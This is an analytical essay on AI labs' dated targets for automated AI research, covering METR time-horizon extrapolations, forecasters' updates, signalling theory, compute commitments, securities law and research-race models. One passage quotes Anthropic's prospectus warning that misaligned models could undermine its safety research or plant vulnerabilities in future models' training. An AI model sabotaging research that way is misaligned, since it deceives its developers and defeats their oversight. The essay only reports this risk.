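AI comes closest to meeting the criterion of using any digital interface, since agents already browse the web and operate ordinary software. Anthropic did not specify how well AI must control laboratory and factory equipment, so almost any successful demonstration would count.

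The system must also work alone on complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks". The relevant measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's figures in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. However, Anthropic expected the system to work "much like a highly capable employee would". Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met its employee standard, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

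The remaining property in the forecast is intellectual ability that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI systems have proved major theorems this year, so the forecast looks accurate in mathematics. The systems' judgement is weaker. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

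If "early 2027" means by the end of March, developers have less than four months to close these gaps. That is not impossible at the current pace, but Amodei no longer expects it that soon.

### Meeting a date by following the trend

METR's November figure strengthens OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern, since the definition only requires the system to complete some tasks that would take a person a few days. But OpenAI needed no special knowledge to choose September 2026 as its target.

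*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled about every four months. If *H* is the horizon now and *d* is the doubling time in months, the horizon after *t* months is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

When OpenAI announced the goal in October 2025, Pachocki estimated that models could handle tasks of about five hours. METR measured nearly the same for Claude Opus 4.5, released soon afterwards. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach 34 hours after eleven months, or just over four working days. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach 15 hours, or just under two working days. OpenAI's goal of "a few days" by September 2026 therefore roughly matched the faster trend. OpenAI still had to build the system, but its success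 is stronger evidence that the trend continued than that OpenAI can foresee breakthroughs.

A company can also make a date easier to meet by defining the goal late, as OpenAI did with the intern and could do again with the researcher.

### Extending the trend to March 2028

The same formula gives a rough projection for OpenAI's second date, March 2028. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, 25 months before that date, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's newest figure, from November 2026, is about 40 hours, with 16 months left. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months.

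| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, early 2026 | 1,480 hours (37 working weeks) | 910 hours (23 weeks) | 140 hours (under 4 weeks) |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 870 hours (22 weeks) | 640 hours (16 weeks) | 200 hours (5 weeks) |

With the newer starting point and either of the faster rates, AI would complete half of the tasks that take a person four or five months. Many research projects are no longer than that, so the March 2028 date also seems to follow fairly directly from the trend. At the older rate, AI would complete half of the tasks that take a person about five weeks, which would hardly be enough for the larger projects Pachocki described.

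These numbers are less precise than they look. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. If the estimate doubled every four months, that range would be 10 weeks to nearly two and a half years by March 2028. METR added much longer tasks in November, but only estimated how long they would take people.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about five months of progress at the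 current rate.

It is also unclear whether each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's earlier tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. But extending the trend to tasks lasting months means guessing whether difficulty at those lengths rises steadily or barely changes.

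An AI with a four-month horizon would not necessarily have an even chance of completing every four-month project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A research system with the same pattern would fail at some kinds of project however often it tried.

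### Tests and real work

METR's tasks were mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer could check. The people who set the human times were skilled but knew no more about the project than a new employee would. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the best-supported sceptical argument from this difference. Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's data on real work with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

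The choice of 80% probably exaggerates the gap. Real work includes tasks with missing information or no solution, and if these make up even a tenth of the total, an agent has to complete about 89% of the rest to reach 80%. But the gap is still large at 50%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which suggests a horizon on real work of around two hours, compared with METR's 40 hours. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 32 hours, or four working days, by March 2028. An agent that could complete half of all four-day tasks on its own would be a very good intern, but not the researcher OpenAI has described.

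This calculation is also fragile, because people tend to delegate harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished without help nearly tripled between March and October, which suggests that they were still improving. Still, anyone who expects OpenAI to meet its 2028 target has to believe that performance on real work will catch up with performance on tests, or that the remaining gap won't matter.

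### What outsiders expect

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects automated researchers before OpenAI's target date. It forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", defined as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. This is a higher bar than OpenAI's target, a researcher that would work under human supervision.

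In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They also put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

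The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then tried several ways of estimating the date:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
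- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI leads gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

These results are less independent than they look because they draw heavily on evidence from a single company, much of it redacted. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so measurement error may explain part of the surprise in November. Lifland and colleagues could not say with any confidence why their model had been wrong.

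The group's forecasts also change a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The group stopped relying on time horizons alone in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would. That objection also applies to the extrapolation above.

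Forecasters outside the labs have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Cotra's forecast was too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered this much too conservative, and METR's figure reached about 40 hours in November.

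Others have also moved their estimates earlier, as the AI Futures Project did. Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. The researcher Tom Davidson also concluded from METR's study that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He was less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck. A shortage could still appear later.

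Naam expects much slower progress. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that AI will spread gradually like other technologies, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The evidence about what AI does in ordinary work today favours the sceptics, but the AI Futures Project has the better evidence that progress has recently sped up.

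Most outsiders who give dates now give one earlier than OpenAI's target of March 2028. OpenAI has not changed that target since October 2025. It was still earlier than Kokotajlo's median in August, but by November it was later than the whole group's forecast.

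## What the declarations tell investors

Outside forecasts can help an investor judge whether OpenAI's date of March 2028 is realistic, but not whether OpenAI believes it. Executives know far more than investors about how the research is going. They also raise money more easily when investors are optimistic, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and binds nobody. A "costly signal" is an action that is informative because someone who did not believe the claim behind it would lose too much by taking it.

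### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, gives the standard model of cheap talk. One side makes a claim about something it knows. The other side can't check the claim, and knows that the speaker's interests differ somewhat from its own. Crawford and Sobel showed that such claims can still convey rough information, but less of it as the two sides' interests diverge.

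Suppose a company's research stands somewhere on a scale from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (about to succeed), with every position equally likely. Investors want an accurate estimate, while the company wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high. If investors believed exact figures, a company at 0.5 would announce 0.6, so exact figures aren't credible. But investors can believe a company that says only whether it is above or below 0.3, and they will then estimate 0.65 or 0.15, the middle of each range. A company at 0.2 would like investors to think 0.3, and 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, so it gains nothing by lying. If the company wants estimates to be at least 0.25 too high, investors can't believe even a rough message like this, and they learn nothing. They also learn nothing from a company that only wants the highest possible valuation.

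Michael Spence described the alternative in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. In a version of Spence's example, employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education, which they take as a sign of ability, and 1 to everyone else. That education costs an ordinary worker 1.5 in money and effort but an able worker only 0.75. Since the extra wage is 1, only able workers gain by getting the degree, so it reveals ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If the degree cost both kinds of worker the same, it would reveal nothing about ability, however high the cost.

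A dated target starts out as cheap talk. OpenAI spent nothing to name March 2028, and Altman made failure less embarrassing by admitting in advance that it was possible. But when the date arrives, outsiders can partly check whether the company met its target, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model. A company that misses its date may find it harder to raise money, which should worry a company that is bluffing more than one that expects to succeed. So a date is also a costly signal, though a weak one. It is weaker still if the company defines the target and judges its own success, as OpenAI does. AI companies have also missed dates before and gone on to raise record sums. Meta's goal of personal superintelligence has no date, so it doesn't carry even this small risk.

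### The money behind the words

The companies have also committed enormous amounts of money, mostly for compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models.

OpenAI announced its target dates along with a plan for roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East put the total cost of ownership at about $1.4 trillion, or $47 billion per gigawatt. Total cost of ownership normally includes running equipment as well as buying it, so OpenAI would pay over many years. Altman also wanted to eventually add a gigawatt every week, conditional on rising revenue and confidence in the models. At the same price, that would cost about $2.4 trillion a year. OpenAI can drop this goal at no cost, so investors can learn very little from it.

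Meta is already spending the money. On its July 2026 earnings call, it reported capital spending of $31.1 billion for the quarter and forecast $130 billion to $145 billion for the year. *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, had fallen from $8.55 billion to $784 million in a year. Meta could afford the spending because it made $18.8 billion in operating income that quarter and held $90.3 billion in cash and securities.

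Anthropic disclosed its obligations as it prepared for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Before an IPO in the United States, a company must file a Form S-1, which contains its prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the first version, from October 26, and as much as $750 billion including leases of computing chips. Anthropic amended the document on November 2, and Fortune then put the company's total future commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

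| Company | Statement | Money | Nature of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | About $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts | Total cost over many years |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence "in the next few years" | $130–145 billion in 2026 | One year's capital spending |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI, probably by mid-2028 if progress continues | About $895 billion | Future commitments, much of it due whatever the demand |

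These amounts measure different things, so OpenAI's larger figure does not mean that it is more confident than Meta. The last column matters more, because a company can cut planned spending but would have to pay a lot to get out of a signed contract.

Investors could learn more from Amodei's warning early in 2026 about going bankrupt by misjudging growth than from another forecast of powerful AI, because the warning showed how far he was prepared to rely on his forecasts. By November, Anthropic looked much less cautious. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes CNBC's report that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion. At that rate, $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue.

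Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion in cash before Anthropic's IPO. The IPO raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Together, these sums cover less than a quarter of the commitments, so most of the money has to come from customers or further fundraising. As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business, and many could reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow" its customer base and expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

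Amodei's warning about being a year too early therefore now applies to Anthropic. His caution is compatible with the commitments if Anthropic's growth since the winter justified buying more compute. But the commitments depend on customers continuing to buy, which they could do for years even if no one builds what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses".

### What a purchase reveals

Some invented numbers show how a purchase can reveal what a company believes. Suppose compute costs $100 billion and returns $150 billion if a new capability arrives on time, but only $60 billion if it is late. If the company thinks the probability of "on time" is *p*, it expects a return, in billions, of

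150*p* + 60(1 − *p*).

The expected return exceeds the $100 billion cost only if *p* is above 40/90, or 44%. A company that privately put the chance at 20% would expect a return of $78 billion, and so a loss of $22 billion. The purchase meets Spence's condition because its expected net cost is higher for a doubtful company than for a confident one.

Buying the compute shows only a company's minimum confidence that it will meet its target. A company that is 45% confident and one that is 95% confident would both buy it. Even a company acting in good faith could buy the compute and announce a date it thinks it will probably miss.

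The minimum also depends heavily on how much the compute would be worth if the capability were late.

| Return if late | Minimum probability of "on time" |
|---|---|
| $30 billion | 58% |
| $60 billion | 44% |
| $90 billion | 17% |
| $100 billion or more | None |

In the bottom row, the company can't lose, so it would buy even if it were certain the capability would be late. Investors would then learn nothing about the date from the purchase.

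Borrowing has a similar effect. Suppose the owners put in $20 billion, borrow the other $80 billion and can walk away from the debt. Ignoring interest, they keep $70 billion after repaying the debt if the capability is on time. If it is late, the lenders take the $60 billion and the owners lose their $20 billion. The owners then come out ahead on average whenever *p* is above 29%. Lenders who understood this would charge more interest, which would raise that threshold again. But an investor who wants to know what executives believe should still ask who would lose the money if the executives were wrong.

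### Why spending is a noisy signal

In July 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was receiving many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". This suggests that the company might belong in the bottom row of the table. If Meta could sell the capacity at a profit, it did not need to believe in superintelligence to justify the purchase.

Zuckerberg did not want to sell most of the computing capacity, though, and said taking the short-term profit would be foolish. Turning down a premium is also costly, so his refusal is some evidence that he meant it and expects Meta to earn more by using the chips than by renting them out. But none of the uses he had in mind, such as better advertising, requires an AI that surpasses people in every way.

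Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said more explicitly that Meta's distribution should allow it to use the capacity for valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". She also said that the company was trying to maximise its capacity for 2026 and 2027, but for 2028 and beyond was mainly securing land, power and networks. It would decide later whether to buy the chips, which are among the most expensive items. This is sensible planning, and it means Meta has not yet made an expensive bet on what AI will be able to do in 2028.

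The premium exists because compute is scarce, and it might not last. If AI progress disappointed across the industry, many companies would try to rent out chips at once and the price would fall. But if only one company's research was late, its chips would keep their value because its rivals would want them. Buying compute is therefore much more a bet on overall demand for AI than on whether one laboratory meets its target date.

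Investors can learn more from how a company uses its compute than from how much it buys. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Spending about four times as much on future models as on running current ones is hard to explain unless Anthropic expects the future models to be much better. But these figures don't show how much compute went to agents doing research and how much to ordinary training, and a company could spend the whole amount on research that people had designed.

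### How share prices have reacted

Share prices could in theory show whether investors believe a declaration. The ideal test would be a declaration made on a day without other news, but none of the well-known ones came on such a day.

On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg published his letter about personal superintelligence in the morning, and Meta reported its quarterly results after the market closed. The shares then rose by about 10%, as Axios reported in *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat*. The results are enough to explain the rise. Meta earned $7.14 per share, compared with the $5.88 analysts had expected, and its revenue was $2.7 billion higher than expected. Even the bottom of its forecast range for the next quarter was above the analysts' estimate. Investors had also had several hours to read the letter before the shares jumped. Zuckerberg did repeat the letter's claims on the earnings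 call, so they may have contributed a little.

A year later, on July 28, 2026, Zuckerberg made much the same promise, writing in the Wall Street Journal that AI might soon bring personal superintelligence to everyone. Meta reported its results the next day, and this time the shares fell 4.2% in after-hours trading. Again, the results probably explain the move. Ortutay reported earnings of $6.18 per share against an expected $7.19, after $2.4 billion of legal charges and $1.2 billion of severance costs. The middle of Meta's revenue forecast was also below what analysts expected. Investors may also have disliked the collapse in free cash flow, which would mean they doubted the bet on AI, but nobody can separate their reaction to it from their reaction to the other bad news.

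The share price moved in opposite directions after two similar promises, each time in the direction the ordinary financial results would suggest. A rise on the day of a declaration is therefore poor evidence that investors believed it, though two cases can't prove that investors ignore talk of superintelligence.

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it announced its dates, so there was no share price reaction to measure. Anthropic's IPO gives a little more evidence. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met one of its own safety thresholds, concerning AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It planned to charge $70 to $78 per share but settled on $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The shares rose to just over $97 on the first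 day, while American share indexes were at their lowest in seven months (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

The statement evidently didn't scare investors off, and some may have bought the shares because of it. But they were also buying a company whose revenue for the first nine months was about 13 times that of a year earlier. There was no market price before the IPO, and the closest substitute was prediction markets, in which people bet on Anthropic's valuation. Mowshowitz noted that these fell by about 4% on news of slower revenue growth in the third quarter. They showed no equally clear reaction to a claim about automated research.

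### What the law lets a company promise

Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The act explicitly covers management's plans and objectives, so it fits a declared target well.

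That is why Meta opens its earnings calls by warning that actual results may differ materially and that it has no obligation to update its statements. An investor who loses money because superintelligence doesn't arrive "in the next few years" would be very unlikely to win in court. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla shareholders who accused the company of exaggerating its progress towards self-driving cars. One reason was that the law protected statements about future plans.

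The protection has important gaps:

- It covers only companies that already report regularly to the SEC. OpenAI was not one of them when it announced its dates.
- It excludes statements that a company makes in connection with an IPO, so Anthropic could not rely on it when it sold its first shares.
- It applies to private lawsuits, and the SEC can still bring its own cases.
- It doesn't cover statements about the present.

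The last gap matters for claims that a target has been met. OpenAI's September announcement that it had a research intern described something that already existed. So did Zuckerberg's 2025 claim that Meta had seen "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves, though a court might find that claim too vague to mislead anyone.

The best-known enforcement cases over AI concern claims about the present. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI. In April 2025, it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed users' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

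The Presto Automation case is closer to OpenAI's claim about its research intern. Presto sold software that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors by claiming the product eliminated human order-taking, when people had to step in on the great majority of orders. OpenAI's agents also needed frequent help, but OpenAI disclosed this along with its claim and defined the intern as working under human direction. Even someone who thinks that definition was too easy to meet would find it hard to accuse OpenAI of deception.

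Anthropic faced a stricter standard in its IPO. Investors who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a material false statement in the registration document without proving that the company intended to deceive. Honest forecasts are still fairly safe, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in such a document is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the company can be liable if it leaves out facts that undermine the opinion. Anthropic could therefore tell investors that it expected rapid progress, provided it believed this and did not hide evidence to the contrary.

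The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus, so the filing is not evidence that the government has checked the claims.

### Anthropic's prospectus and its public statements

The prospectus and its amendments contain some of Anthropic's most consequential statements about automated research. Anthropic wrote in the October version that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also wrote that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. These statements are consistent with what Anthropic publishes elsewhere, including its estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its research and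 development in August.

On November 2, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) gives a fuller translation of the passage, in which Anthropic also admitted that it had previously failed to notice in time a large increase in the speed of its research, and that this could happen again. Eight days later, Anthropic replaced "may imminently meet" with a determination that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before the determination, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain.

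Zinner is right that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. But an investor who read only the first would think Anthropic's progress was much less dramatic than one who read the second.

The law may help explain the change. A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, go ahead partly on those grounds. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to stop writing "may" once it had made up its mind.

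Sceptics mentioned by 凤凰网 point out that a prospectus is also publicity, and that a claim to be close to self-improving AI may be sales talk. They are partly right, because investors can also take a warning that the technology is improving dangerously fast as a sign of rapid progress. But the claim deserves more weight in a prospectus than on a podcast, because Anthropic is liable for it and regulators who are considering restrictions on AI can read it too.

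Its appearance among the risks means less, because lawyers have every reason to list anything that could go wrong, and Anthropic filled about 94 of roughly 300 pages with risks. Before the prospectus was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor about the collapse of civilisation. In the actual prospectus, Anthropic similarly warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe involving AI.

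Nolan called the risk disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public, whereas Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic played down the danger. They are using different standards. The prospectus is extraordinary compared with those of other companies, but restrained compared with Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei was also more cheerful in his video for prospective investors, where he spoke of creating "an age of miracles" if the company got things right, though he also mentioned the risks.

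The largest difference concerns recursive self-improvement. In its June essay on the subject, Anthropic asked AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covered the warning on June 5, four days after Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft S-1. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting "closing the loop" (AI that helps build better AI) as the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

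These positions are compatible, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. But someone reading the essay would see self-improvement mainly as a danger to prepare for, while an investor learns that Anthropic's commercial success depends on some version of it.

Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that Anthropic has told investors it does not expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision, even once that is technically possible. This matters to anyone who buys the shares because of Clark's forecast that AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, since Anthropic doesn't plan to let it do so alone.

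Shareholders could not easily change that plan. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board. If Anthropic decided to delay a model for safety reasons, investors could sell their shares but could not bring in managers who would release it sooner.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus that investors could compare with its executives' statements. Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer who used to work at Goldman Sachs, noted in October that OpenAI had already filed a draft and that people now expected its IPO in 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, its lawyers will have to decide whether to include the March 2028 target in a document for which the company is liable, without the usual protection for forward-looking statements. Companies usually keep such projections out of an IPO prospectus, so investors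 could infer little from the date's absence. Because of the legal risk, including it would be much stronger evidence of OpenAI's confidence than Altman's livestream.

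## What the declarations tell rivals

Competitors are harder to fool than investors because they run similar experiments and hire people who recently worked for the company making the claim. A declaration can still change their plans. A lab may turn to something else if it thinks it is hopelessly behind, or spend more if it learns that automated AI research is more valuable or closer than it thought. A declaration can also attract researchers or give a whole industry a date to plan for.

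Rivals learned from OpenAI's October 2025 livestream that the company thought it could build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The goal itself was not a secret. The Information wrote the next day that such a researcher had long been "the holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

### Announcing something that does not exist

A preannouncement is a public announcement of a product or capability before it exists. Software companies are notorious for them, and for "vaporware", which arrives very late or never. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products preannounced between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% were more than three months late. They argued that some companies had knowingly announced products too early in order to deter competitors, though software is often late for innocent reasons.

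*Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) showed that a company can keep competitors out of its market by bluffing about a new product, even when they know that companies bluff. Only the established company knows whether it can bring out a new version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up entering the market would earn $10 million if there is no new version and lose $5 million if there is one. It should enter only if it puts the chance of a new version below two thirds. If every established company announces a new version and 70% of them really have one, the start-up stays out, even when the company it faces is one of the 30% that are bluffing. If only 60% have one, the start-up enters despite the announcement.

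Competitors can also infer from an announcement that the company thinks the market is worth pursuing. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* examines this problem when a company and a potential competitor each have their own estimate of the market. A company that forecasts badly, and gains little from exciting its customers early, does best to bluff. A company that forecasts well reveals valuable information by announcing, so it should keep quiet unless it gains a lot from early demand, in which case it should announce truthfully.

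Rivals probably learned from OpenAI's date that a leading lab, with its own unpublished results, considered automated research feasible within two and a half years. Google could act on that without believing that OpenAI would get there first.

The date is less useful for keeping competitors out. Vaporware often works because customers wait for the promised product instead of buying a rival's, but hardly anyone would put off subscribing to Claude in 2026 because OpenAI might have an automated researcher in 2028. OpenAI's main rivals were also already in the market and could afford to stay in it.

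Whether rivals believe a date depends partly on the company's record. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) treats preannouncements as cheap talk but finds that they can be partly informative when a company has a reputation to protect. Breaking such promises also seems to be expensive. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) found that for 101 companies that missed deadlines for introducing products, announcing the delay cut market value by 5.25% on average. Altman protected OpenAI's reputation by admitting that it might fail, but this also made the date less frightening to competitors.

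*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists three other reasons why companies may reveal their research, drawn from earlier work on patent races. A company may want to show strength and commitment, drive out competitors who dislike risk, or establish prior art (published work that stops anyone else from patenting the same idea). A declared target could serve either of the first two purposes, but it can't establish prior art because it doesn't describe an invention.

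### Collaborators and shared dates

Some announcements are aimed at potential collaborators rather than competitors. The economist Peter Klein lists unfinished papers on his CV, and someone once asked him whether this was academic vaporware, intended to scare others off the topic. In *Vapor Articles*, Klein (2007) replied that most academics do it to attract potential collaborators. By announcing its dates, OpenAI similarly told researchers who want to automate AI research where they could do that work. Since the best of them can choose their employer, recruiting them may matter more to OpenAI than discouraging Google.

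A date can also help companies plan when they depend on one another. From the early 1990s, American chip makers published a shared roadmap, which became international later in the decade. It described what each generation of chips would require from areas such as materials and lithography (printing circuits with light), up to about 15 years ahead, and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. A supplier could start work on a machine years before anyone ordered it, expecting the other suppliers to be ready at the same time. The roadmap also gave companies dates to beat. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001, but the 1997 edition moved them up to 1999.

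OpenAI alone chose the March 2028 target, without publishing the technical steps, and no major rival has adopted it. AI labs also don't depend on each other's research arriving on schedule. METR's time-horizon trend is the closest thing they have to a shared roadmap, and anyone can extend it to roughly the same dates. Clark's forecast also ends in 2028, but he did not base it on OpenAI's plans.

### A model of two labs and one prize

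Economists often model a research race as a contest in which effort improves a competitor's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth *V*, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A lab that spends *x* while its rival spends *y* expects a profit of

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

If a lab spends *x*, its rival spends *y* and the prize is worth *V*, spending one more unit raises the lab's expected winnings by about *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)². The lab should keep spending until this gain falls to 1, the cost of the extra unit. The labs are identical, so *x* equals *y*, and each spends *V*/4. If *V* is 100, each spends 25, wins half the time and makes an expected profit of 25.

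If one lab's declaration convinces both labs that the prize is worth 200, each spends 50. If it instead convinces them that the declarer's effort counts three times as much, perhaps because its agents are better, the declarer's chance of winning becomes 3*x*/(3*x* + *y*). Each lab then spends 3*V*/16, or 18.75 for a prize of 100. The declarer will probably win, so the rival has less reason to spend and the declarer can spend less too.

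| What both labs believe | Each spends | Declarer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal labs, prize of 100 | 25 | 50% |
| Equal labs, prize of 200 | 50 | 50% |
| Declarer's effort counts triple, prize of 100 | 18.75 | 75% |
| Declarer's effort counts triple, prize of 200 | 37.5 | 75% |

A real declaration could easily have both effects, as in the bottom row, where spending rises by half. The declarer's effort would have to count almost six times as much as the rival's to keep spending from rising when the prize doubles.

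The result also depends on what the labs believed before the declaration. A declaration slows this race if it convinces labs that had thought themselves equal that one is ahead. But if everyone had thought the declarer was behind by a factor of three, and the declaration showed that it had caught up, each lab's spending would rise from 18.75 to 25.

A successful bluff brings the declarer a modest gain. If the rival wrongly believes the declarer has a triple advantage and cuts its spending to 18.75, the declarer maximizes its profit by spending about 24.6. It then wins 57% of the time, and its expected profit rises from 25 to 32. The rival's profit hardly changes, because the money it saves almost makes up for its lower chance of winning.

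Discouraging one lab achieves even less when there are more of them. Five equal labs would spend 16 each, or 80 in total. If one dropped out, the other four would each raise their spending to 18.75, for a total of 75.

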